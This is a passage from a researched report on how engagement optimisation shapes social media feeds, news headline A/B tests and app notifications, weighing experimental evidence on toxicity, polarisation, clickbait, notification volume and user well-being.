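The size of the drop in engagement is disputed. An early draft estimated that hiding the most toxic 7% of content on Facebook cut total consumption by 20%. Cunningham finds this hard to believe, since people would have to give up almost two other posts for each one the extension hid. He also wasn't convinced that the researchers had ruled out uneven dropout from the two groups. They were still revising the paper in May 2026, so the figure may have changed. It is easier to accept that engagement fell at all, because Cunningham himself writes that demoting offensive or abusive content often makes people come back less.

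In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxicity triggers curiosity, which fits the two-selves model. If impulsive curiosity was keeping people on the platforms, the lost time was bad for the companies but possibly good for the users. But some people may have wanted to read the quarrels, and a fall in minutes doesn't distinguish them from people who were reading on impulse.

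### Demoting partisan hostility on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts down the feed instead of hiding them. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025. The experiment involved 1,256 American users of X during the summer before the 2024 election. An AI model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

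In two experiments, participants used their normal feed for three days before a browser extension reordered posts for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The table shows how each experiment's results differed from those of its comparison group, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

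| Measure | Hostile posts demoted | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. When the researchers asked afterwards about the whole week, they found no significant difference in emotions.

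Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the change in warmth to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. But their experiment lasted a week, so it can't show that the change would persist.

They also found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect would be small, but their figures don't rule out a larger one. People with fewer hostile posts in their feeds had a repost rate of 0.46%, against 0.74% in the comparison group (38% lower), and a like rate of 4.15%, against 4.96% (16% lower). The experiment was too small to distinguish these differences from chance, so it doesn't show that demoting hostile posts would leave engagement unchanged.

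### Five new rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger experiment from September 2024 to February 2025. They changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for American users who had installed a browser extension, and analysed 9,386 of them. Each person got either the normal feeds or one of five new rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

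- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with others that an AI model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

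Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. This result barely deserves confidence. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but the experiment had ten main outcomes. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one such result. All five estimates pointed the same way, which strengthens the evidence. The estimates for the ranking that added news and the one that moved down insults and outrage were each significant on their own, at about 0.04 SD.

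The effect on use differed by platform. Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If X was trying to maximise time on the site, some other rankings did that better than its own. The experiment covered only desktop computers, though, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD. Most of that came from the added news (0.068 SD) and the posts that challenged stereotypes (0.064 SD). Both showed people unfamiliar sources, and someone who opens Facebook for family photos may not want an article about the budget. The news ranking reduced polarisation but left people less pleased with what they saw, so a feed that is better for politics may not be one that users would choose, even on reflection.

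### Switching X's own ranking on

Removing a ranking may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya tested this on X in the summer of 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed for seven weeks (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

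Among participants who had been using the chronological feed before the study, those the researchers moved to For You engaged more, and their political opinions shifted right by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and inflation, were more critical of the investigations into Donald Trump, and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine. Costa notes in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that they did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans or more hostile to the other party.

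Moving people from For You to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their opinions. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) summarises the researchers' explanation that For You promoted right-wing activists and users began to follow them. Those accounts stayed in people's feeds after the switch.

If that is right, ranking still influences a chronological feed. This suggests another possible explanation for the null result of Guess and colleagues, whose participants may have kept attitudes and lists of followed accounts that years of ranking had helped to form.

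The asymmetry is weaker evidence than the main result. Participants were randomly assigned a feed for the study, but they had chosen their earlier feed themselves. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra points out that personality or strong political views could affect both that choice and how people respond to a new feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, adds that the most engaging political content happened to be conservative at the time, so the shift could go the other way elsewhere.

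The study also makes it harder to say what users want. These users chose to follow the activists, which is better evidence of a preference than a click, but they might never have wanted the activists' posts if For You had not shown them first.

### Why satisfaction and well-being barely move

Even large changes to ranking seldom move broad outcomes by as much as 0.05 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook's 2018 overhaul, which ranked posts by what the company called "meaningful social interactions", raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 20% of users gave that rating before, the increase amounts to about one more user in a thousand. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a group held out from it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being.

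The order of posts is a small part of most people's lives, and even leaving Facebook altogether improved mood by only 0.060 SD in the 2020 deactivation experiment. If a better ranking did a tenth as much good (0.006 SD), an experiment would need about 436,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by the standard calculation. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people, if it split them evenly, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.018 SD or larger. A better ranking could still improve mood more than leaving does, because people who leave lose what they liked about Facebook, while people with a better feed would keep it.

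Answers to narrow questions are easier to change than answers to broad ones. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising their general well-being was much harder. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on overall well-being. Similarly, Piccardi and colleagues measured a change in anger while people were scrolling, but found no clear change in the survey at the end.

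### Does ranking matter little, or do the tests miss its effects?

Feed ranking may really have only small effects on users' politics and moods, which have many other causes. Readers can also scroll past posts they dislike. The Facebook and Instagram experiments ran for months during a bitter election, when a harmful feed had ample opportunity to do damage. On this reading, people use a ranked feed more because it is more useful or entertaining, and a company does them little harm by using their behaviour to rank posts.

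An experiment of a few months might miss slow effects. *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls on platforms to keep holdout groups for at least 12 months and publish the results. Stray and colleagues think six months was probably enough for their experiment, because readers seem to adjust to a new ranking within about three. But the people who write posts may take longer to adjust, and most of their audience still had the old feeds during the experiment.

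Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking changes the supply of posts for everyone, because posters learn which messages spread. Milli and colleagues make the same argument against reading too much into the null result on Facebook and Instagram.

An experiment comparing ranked and chronological feeds could miss much of ranking's effect if ranking also changes what people post. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of posts are toxic before a platform introduces ranking, and that the toxic share of the ranked feed is 1.5 times the share among all posts by the accounts people follow, roughly as the French audit of Twitter found. At first, the ranked feed is 3% toxic. Over two years, writers notice what does well, and the toxic share of their posts rises to 4%. The ranked feed is now 6% toxic and the chronological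 feed 4%. An experiment at that point would find a difference of 2 percentage points, although the toxic share of what readers see has risen by 4 points, from 2% before ranking to 6%.

There is some evidence that changing a feed's ranking also changes what people post. *Producer Engagement* describes a field experiment in which Twitter showed some users' posts to more people. Most of these users did not significantly change their behaviour, but some posted much more and spent far longer on the site. A minority could therefore change what everyone reads. The toxicity experiment suggests that tone can spread too, since people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote fewer themselves. Neither experiment shows that writers become angrier because a ranking favours angry posts.

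The supply of content can also change because creators leave. Cunningham believes that Facebook drove original creators to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, partly by letting copied posts spread. Users in a holdout group would have lost those creators too, so no comparison among Facebook users would show the loss.

Experiments that change the ranking for only some users could also miss benefits. A ranking that favours careful posts might encourage people to write more of them, and Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation further if a platform adopted them for everyone. To measure either effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, so that writers and their readers had the same ranking, and compare them with communities that kept the old one.

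## Do the headlines that win click tests satisfy readers?

Writers learn what does well by watching what spreads, and many news sites learn faster by testing headlines on their readers. These tests have produced very good data on what people click on but almost none on what they thought of the story afterwards. Studies that asked readers found that people often click on a story that turns out not to be what they wanted. But those studies don't show that winning headlines disappoint people more often than losing ones.

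### How a headline test works

A reporter or editor writes several headlines for the same story, often two to five, and loads them into testing software. When a reader opens the homepage, the software shows one at random. It then calculates each headline's click-through rate, which is its clicks divided by the number of times it appeared (its impressions). *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2019), which draws on interviews with people who run such tests, reports that some systems automatically show the winner to everyone, while others leave the decision to the newsroom.

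The tests can be very short. At *The Washington Post*, a test ended once the software identified a winner with 95% confidence. If it had not done so after 20 minutes, it chose the headline with the highest click-through rate, according to Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) in *Reading dies in complexity*.

Suppose a local paper has a story about the council's vote on the cycle lane and shows each of two headlines to 10,000 readers.

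| | "What the council isn't telling you about the cycle lane" | "Council to vote on cycle lane on 12 May" |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 150 |
| Click-through rate | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Share of clickers who finish the story | 30% | 60% |
| Completed reads | 60 | 90 |
| Readers who click and give up | 140 | 60 |

The first headline wins the click test by a margin that luck alone would rarely produce. The newspaper then shows it to everyone and gets a third fewer completed reads than the second headline would have brought. The second headline also helps people the table leaves out, because a reader who only wanted the date of the vote learns it without clicking.

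The first headline draws a third more clicks, so if more than 45% of the people who clicked on it finished the story, it would produce more completed reads and the test would have led to the right choice.

### Which wording wins

The largest public collection of headline tests comes from Upworthy, an American site that set out in 2012 to draw large audiences to "stuff that matters". It became known for headlines that withheld the point of the story. Matias, Munger and colleagues published the results of 32,487 tests the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021). A typical test compared four or five versions of a headline and image. Each version appeared about 3,600 times and drew 54 clicks, according to *LOLA* (2024), a paper on using language models in such tests. With so few clicks, luck would typically move a version's total by about seven in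 either direction, so the archive is most useful when researchers pool thousands of tests.

The archive gives the number of impressions and clicks for each version. It has no reader ratings or data on individuals, so it can't show whether anyone finished a story, liked it or came back.

Matias (2024) reports that 22% of the tests, those run from June 2013 to January 2014, probably did not assign readers properly. A web cache seems to have shown everyone the same version for a while before moving on to the next. The research teams that had published findings from the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

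In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of the tests. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39%, so each additional negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 impressions.

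Whole headlines differed by much more. In one test, "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had a click-through rate of 0.83%. Another headline for the same story, which ended "But It Still Crushed Me", had a rate of 1.10%, about a third higher.

Words associated with sadness raised clicks, while moral language and words associated with joy or fear lowered them. Anger had no detectable effect. Research on social media, by contrast, finds that hostile and moral-emotional posts get more shares. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they also care about how they look to others. If so, share counts may exaggerate how much anger people want to read.

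Robertson and colleagues also write that their results "make no claims regarding the subjective experience of readers". Someone may click on a sad headline and be glad to have read the story. But a slight drop in satisfaction could cancel out a 2.3% increase in clicks. For example, if half of the people who click normally finish a story, and a negative word lowers that share to below 48.9%, fewer people finish the story despite the extra clicks.

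Vaguer headlines win some click tests and lose others. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) scored headlines for concreteness, or how easily a reader could picture what the words referred to. They estimate that when all the versions in a test were very vague, a more concrete headline had a click-through rate of 0.91%, compared with 0.86% for a vaguer one. When all the versions were very concrete, they estimate a rate of 1.17% for the vaguer headline and 1.06% for the more concrete one. A headline could therefore lose clicks by revealing too little or too much, which may explain why earlier experiments on curiosity headlines disagreed.

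In about half of the study's 8,977 tests of Upworthy headlines, however, a vaguer headline was likely to draw more clicks, while a more concrete one was likely to in only 9%. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias point out that Upworthy's audience may have been unusually fond of vague headlines.

A win may also be a poor predictor of what readers will click on next time. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) studied 140,918 tests on 293 news sites. The median winner's click-through rate was 23% above the average for its test, which in a test of two headlines means about 60% more clicks than the loser. But when sites repeated a two-headline test with identical wording, the winner changed 26% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from pure luck. The study left out tests without a clear winner, so the usual gain from testing is probably smaller than 23%.

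### What readers say after clicking

*Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018) reports that people very often click on a news item, read it, and realise it was not what they wanted. A follow-up study, *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019), gave people lists of higher- and lower-quality news on their phones and recorded their behaviour and opinions. Participants liked the lower-quality news less.

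These studies are good evidence that clicks overstate satisfaction, but they compare different stories, whereas a headline test compares headlines for the same story. To show that click tests choose the wrong headline, a study would have to randomly assign readers different headlines for the same story and then ask those who clicked what they thought of it.

Facebook acknowledged in *News Feed FYI* (2014) that clickbait posts tended to get a lot of clicks, so its ranking showed them to more people. But when it surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. The survey asked about feeds in general, though, and someone who prefers informative headlines may still be curious about a particular clickbait story.

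Facebook couldn't survey users about every link, so it inferred disappointment from their behaviour. If people clicked on a link and came straight back, it took this as a sign that they hadn't found what they wanted. The Next Web (2014) reports that Facebook also compared clicks with how much people discussed and shared the story.

A quick return indicates disappointment more reliably than a click indicates approval, but it can also mislead. Digiday objected that the rule might hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently. A reader who wants a football score may find it and leave satisfied within five seconds. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook announced another similar change in August 2016, which suggests that the earlier signals had not solved the problem.

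### How testing changed newsrooms

Editors can reject a misleading headline before readers see it, and many believe this is enough. Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed ten people, most of whom ran or promoted headline testing in newsrooms. All the organisations tested headlines to increase traffic. Eight interviewees disliked clickbait and described it as a trend that publishers had abandoned after readers objected. Editors could veto any headline they considered inaccurate.

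Only one participant described a conflict between winning tests and writing good headlines. Some reporters had told this person that they deliberately wrote "very clickbaity" headlines because a win would bring their stories more views on the site. Participants treated all accurate headlines as equally valid versions of the story and did not worry that choosing by clicks might favour one framing.

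Testing gave more influence to the audience specialists who ran it. One of them said that test results served as an "objective third party" in disagreements with writers over how to present a story. But the tests measure clicks, and an editor who thinks a headline will disappoint readers has no comparable number to cite. The interviews were mainly with people who ran the tests, so reporters might describe more conflict.

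### Testing headlines on language models

Researchers are studying whether AI language models can predict the results of headline tests, which could let publishers choose headlines without waiting for clicks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines when a model can stand in for human readers, using 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) asks models to pick the headline with the higher click-through rate. It also has a model infer from winning headlines the kind of reader whose clicks made them win.

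Both papers use clicks as the correct answer, so a model that predicted clicks perfectly would still choose the cycle lane headline that produced 60 completed reads over the one that produced 90. Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested only the most promising. A publisher could have a model write and compare thousands, which might make the problem worse by selecting much more strongly for whatever attracts clicks, including any wording that misleads readers.

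### The case for trusting the click

People benefit from a good story only if they open it. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias describe an early success of Upworthy's founders, who changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...". The video attracted 17 million views. This was not a randomized test, so other factors may explain some of those views. But if a modest share of the viewers were glad they had watched, the catchier caption probably served more people than the plain one would have.

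A headline that gets many more clicks can disappoint some readers and still produce more completed reads. If the winner of a test gets 60% more clicks, it produces more completed reads unless its finishing rate is more than 37% below the loser's. The numbers in the cycle lane example were chosen so that the winner produced fewer completed reads, and nobody knows how often that happens in real tests.

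In 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post*, Shulman and colleagues found that headlines also got more clicks when they used more common words and more readable sentences. The relationship was weak, as differences in simplicity explained about 0.3% of the variation in the gap between two headlines' click-through rates. In a follow-up experiment with 524 people, those who read simple headlines were better at recognising phrases from them minutes later, by 0.55 standard deviations. Professional writers, including journalists, showed no preference for simple headlines, so testing may correct their mistaken ideas about what readers find clear.

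But simple wording isn't necessarily informative. "You won't believe what she said" uses short, common words and tells the reader nothing about the story. The *Post* results show that publishers can write clearly without losing clicks, but they don't show that candid headlines get more clicks.

### What happens to trust?

A reader who feels tricked by a headline may keep clicking and lose trust in the publisher only after months of disappointment. Most experiments on clickbait measure whether people click on a story or say they intend to read it. Of the nine earlier results that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list, none measures trust. But one of the studies behind those results, by Janet, Richards and Landrum, reports in its title that headline format influenced how people evaluated environmental news but not whether they engaged with it, a difference that a publisher counting only clicks would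 have missed.

The style of headline that wins click tests may lose its appeal over time. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines had much lower click-through rates than its early ones, and suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Readers may have learned to distrust it or become bored with it. The drop could also reflect a change in the site's audience, since the comparison between 2013 and 2015 wasn't randomized.

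None of these studies showed some readers a publisher's most clickable headlines and others its plainest ones for months, then compared how much they trusted the publisher or how many subscribed. Even that experiment would miss any loss of trust caused by other publishers copying the style, as many copied Upworthy's. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley said "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", according to Matias and colleagues.

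## Can fewer notifications please users without losing them?

Headline tests don't record whether disappointed readers later lose trust in a publisher, but an app company can see some of that loss by counting the people who tire of its notifications and switch them off. Several companies say they have sent fewer notifications without losing users, though companies mostly publish changes that worked. In an independent trial, people felt better when their notifications arrived in three daily batches, but more anxious when they received none.

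### Why short tests favour sending more

A push notification appears on a phone even when the app is closed. The user may open it if the company sends one, but has no chance to if it doesn't. Drawing on their work at Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should I send this notification?* that a system that optimizes only for the user's immediate response will therefore always send. The harm comes later, when the user learns to ignore the notifications, switches them off or deletes the app.

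Suppose a social network sends each of its 10,000 users one notification a day, which brings 1,000 visits that would not otherwise have happened. It adds a second, which brings 300 more. Each day, however, 0.2% of the people still receiving notifications switch them off because of the second message. If nobody would have done so with one message a day, then:

visits from notifications on day t = 1,300 × 0.998^t

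| Days after the change | Users still receiving notifications | Visits that day | Compared with one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,300 | +30% |
| 14 | 9,724 | 1,264 | +26% |
| 90 | 8,351 | 1,086 | +9% |
| 131 | 7,693 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 365 | 4,816 | 626 | −37% |

A two-week test of the second daily message would end with visits up by 26%. After about four months, the second message would bring no extra visits, and after about nine months, the company would have had fewer visits in total than if it had sent one message a day. It could have spotted this risk within two weeks by counting the 276 people who had switched off notifications and estimating how often each would otherwise have come back.

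When people leave, the company's data also becomes less representative. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) points out that users who allow notifications are more engaged than the users whose behaviour platforms most want to influence. A company that studies only the people who still receive its messages is studying those who mind them least.

Unsubscribes can build up slowly even when the number of messages stays the same. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes a test on a financial app that compared fixed rules for sending messages with an AI system that chose whom to message and when. The AI system sent messages at a stable rate but led to 21% fewer unsubscribes than the fixed rules, and the gap widened steadily over eight weeks. Annoyance evidently depends on timing and relevance as well as quantity.

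### Two tests that lasted more than a year

Facebook once tested sending people only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A launch test of a week or two would probably have counted against the change. The later rise suggests that people found the app more worth opening, but time spent doesn't measure whether they were more satisfied with it.

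Pinterest got a different result from a long test of badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting. Badges raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The early figure overstated the later gain almost threefold, but a company that wanted more daily users would still have been right to keep the badges.

Most participants in the workshop thought that effects seldom reverse as they did in Facebook's test. They also thought that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make more interesting reading. Facebook's test shows that a short experiment on notifications can get the direction of the long-term effect wrong, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens.

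### Limits for each user

Companies can limit how many notifications each person gets. Pinterest uses machine learning to set the volume of emails and notifications for each user, according to *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, a talk by Zhao, an engineer. *Near Real Time AI Personalization for Notifications at LinkedIn* (2022) describes a system called Air Traffic Controller that controls LinkedIn's volume. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, planned each user's number before the day began, within a total budget. When it tested a replacement for this method for 14 days, 1.9% fewer users revoked permission to send notifications, according to *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026).

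A fixed daily limit is crude because the number of notifications people want changes from day to day. Someone with family in a war zone may want twenty on the day of an attack and none the following week. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to make Twitter decide for each notification whether the benefit of sending it outweighed the later harm.

In Twitter's records, people who had just ignored several notifications in a row were less likely than usual to open the next one. If ignoring one notification makes a person more likely to ignore others, then sending one they will probably ignore reduces later opens. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of opening a notification, and ignoring it would lower their chance of opening each of the next ten from 10% to 9.7%. Sending it gains an average of 0.02 opens now and loses about 0.03 later (0.98 × 10 × 0.003), so the system should not send it.

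The pattern in the records could have another cause. Someone who ignores notifications all week and opens them at weekends would produce the same runs, without one ignored notification leading to the next. The researchers therefore assumed that only part of the pattern was cause and effect, and tried shares of 20%, 40% and 60%.

They tested the new system for 33 days against Twitter's existing one, which sent a notification only if the user's predicted chance of opening it was above a threshold. They also tested sending everything up to the daily limit. The table gives the changes from the existing system.

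| Policy | Change in daily limit | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | None | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | +1 | +22.1% | −14.4% | +0.46% |
| Send everything | +2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Count later effects (20% causal) | +2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Count later effects (40% causal) | None | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
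| Count later effects (60% causal) | +1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues favour the 20% version, which sent fewer notifications and still had slightly more daily users, although that gain is the least statistically certain result in the table. With the highest limit, 25% more notifications produced only about 6% more opens, so people opened the extra ones roughly a fifth as often as the usual ones. But anyone who opens a notification counts as active that day, and sending everything brought in the most daily users, so a company that judged the test by daily users alone would have chosen that option.

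Few people switched off their notifications. Under every policy, the number of users who could receive them stayed within 0.1% of its level under the existing system, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the invented example, 6.4% would have switched them off after 33 days, so real losses may be far slower. Even if the 0.08% drop under the highest limit was real and kept growing at the same rate, and every user lost this way also left Twitter, it would take around seven months to cancel the gain in daily users. This estimate assumes that both percentages refer to groups of about the same size.

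### Fewer notifications on Instagram

A system that predicts clicks can also waste notifications on people who would have opened the app anyway. Instagram used to choose recipients for its daily story digests by predicting clicks. Meta (2022) reports that it switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make, and that it then sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. Users had fewer interruptions, and the company lost nothing if the notifications it dropped had been making no difference.

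Three years later, the company began to lower the priority of notifications that repeated an author or kind of content. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that this significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised the click-through rate.

Companies often treat the click-through rate as a sign of quality. In a one-week test at LinkedIn, an approach based on badge counts raised engagement but lowered the click-through rate, and *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) concludes that users may not have liked the approach. But the rate rises whenever a company stops sending notifications that people ignore. If a user opens two of the ten notifications Instagram sends each day, and Instagram stops sending four of the others, the rate goes from 20% to 33% although the user opens the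 same two. The user may like having fewer interruptions, but the higher rate doesn't show that they value the remaining notifications any more.

### Three batches a day, or none

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested how notifications affect smartphone owners in India. An app on each phone delivered notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm) or never. People could still open any app to check for messages. The main results cover two weeks and the 237 people who completed enough of the daily surveys.

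Hourly batches made almost no difference. The table compares the other two groups with people who got their notifications as usual, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Three batches a day | No notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | +0.07 |
| Mood | +0.49 | −0.07 |
| Sense of being productive | +0.58 | +0.23 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing out | +0.43 | +0.60 |
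| Times the phone was unlocked | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Every difference for the three-batch group except anxiety was statistically significant. For the group with no notifications, only the rises in anxiety and fear of missing out were. (The abstract also lists lower productivity among the effects of batching, which the paper's own averages contradict.)

The benefits are probably smaller than these figures suggest. With about 60 people in each group, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36 SD, and the researchers did not adjust for testing so many outcomes. Almost a third of participants dropped out or skipped too many surveys, although the rate was similar with and without the changes. Participants also knew how their notifications were arriving, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This is less likely because, when asked weeks later, they didn't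 report having noticed the benefits.

A newer trial found no such benefits from switching notifications off. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues randomly assigned 205 people to disable notifications for a week or keep them on. Phone logs showed no effect on how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. Those who disabled notifications also didn't feel more productive, less distracted or more in control. They felt that checking had become less of a habit, but their fear of missing out increased.

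If the groups were equal in size, the trial would often have missed effects smaller than about 0.4 SD, and it could not have detected a half-percent change in daily use like the one at Twitter. It also didn't test batches, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the benefits that Fitz and colleagues found. Both trials suggest that receiving no notifications at all has drawbacks for users.

Some people prefer to switch off only certain notifications. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), Pielot and Rello had 30 volunteers go without any for a day. This made them feel less distracted and more productive, but some were anxious about not replying quickly enough. Afterwards, a third said they were selectively disabling notifications, for example from WhatsApp groups.

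### What longer tests leave unresolved

Facebook's filtered notifications did badly by the company's own measure in the short run but well in the long run, so a longer test was enough to correct the mistake. Pinterest's badges were still bringing in more daily users after a year. If some of those users would have preferred not to have the badges, a longer test of daily use would not detect it. Similarly, Twitter's two strictest policies cut people's notifications by about 13% and lost some daily users. The people who received fewer notifications may have been better off, but all the published measures were of behaviour.

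Batching could create the same conflict. People who got three batches a day unlocked their phones 35% less often than those with normal notifications, and they reported less stress and better concentration. A company that counts visits might therefore record fewer visits from the people who benefited. But the two-week trial did not measure use of each app, and it was too short to show whether the difference would last.

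Notifications can disrupt users even when they don't lead to a visit. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which each notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. Fitz and colleagues cite an estimate of just over sixty notifications a day, which would add up to about seven minutes of disruption, spread across work, meals and conversations. That disruption is modest, but when a user ignores a notification, the company sees only that they didn't click.

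*Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the measures LinkedIn uses to judge its notifications, including sessions, weekly active users, the number sent and the click-through rate. The number of people who switch notifications off, which Twitter and Douyin counted, is a closer measure of what users want because it records a deliberate choice. But someone who is afraid of missing a message from her family will leave notifications on even if they interrupt her often. Participants in the Indian trial wanted about half as many notifications as they thought they received, and they received far more than they thought. Many of a company's users could therefore want fewer notifications even if very few switch them off.

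The fear of missing out may also depend on how quickly other people expect a reply. Fitz and colleagues changed when participants received their messages, but not what their friends and coworkers expected. An employee who sees his manager's 10am question at 3pm has a real reason to worry, and he would have less reason if the whole office received messages in batches.

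## Does optimising for long-term use close the gap?

Companies answer much of the evidence about clicks, headlines and notifications by arguing that people don't keep returning for years to something they dislike, even if a trick may get them to click once. On this view, a company that aims for retention will end up giving users what they value. YouTube wrote in 2012 that it takes more watching as a sign that viewers are happier with what they have found.

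The argument for optimising for long-term use assumes that people gradually leave a service that treats them badly, that the company can detect this in time to act, and that people who keep coming back are getting what they want. Company experiments provide good evidence that people do leave. But detecting this can take months and very large tests, and people also come back for reasons that have little to do with how well a service treats them.

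### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes

Until March 2012, YouTube chose its recommendations by the number of clicks each video received. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), the company compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had flicked past it while channel surfing. YouTube announced that time watched would count for more, and later extended the change to its search results.

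When YouTube first used watch time in its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 post by the company. To show why views are a poor measure of what people value, the post gives the example of a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of people talking about it. Each click counts as a view, although the fan hasn't found the footage.

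It is less clear what YouTube gained. The company said in 2012 that viewers immediately began to spend more time watching, but gave no figure. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Cunningham and colleagues credit the change with a long-term rise in retention, but the 2021 post they cite doesn't mention one.

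Watch time is also a form of engagement. It corrects for misleading thumbnails, because people soon leave a video that isn't what they expected, but it doesn't correct for videos that people watch to the end and regret. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. In the 2021 post, the engineer Cristos Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos. By then YouTube was also asking viewers to rate what they had watched.

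### Do people come back less after a bad experience?

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were worse.

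Bing's executives wanted more queries and more revenue in the long run, but nobody would break a search engine to get them. Kohavi and colleagues resolve the conflict by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

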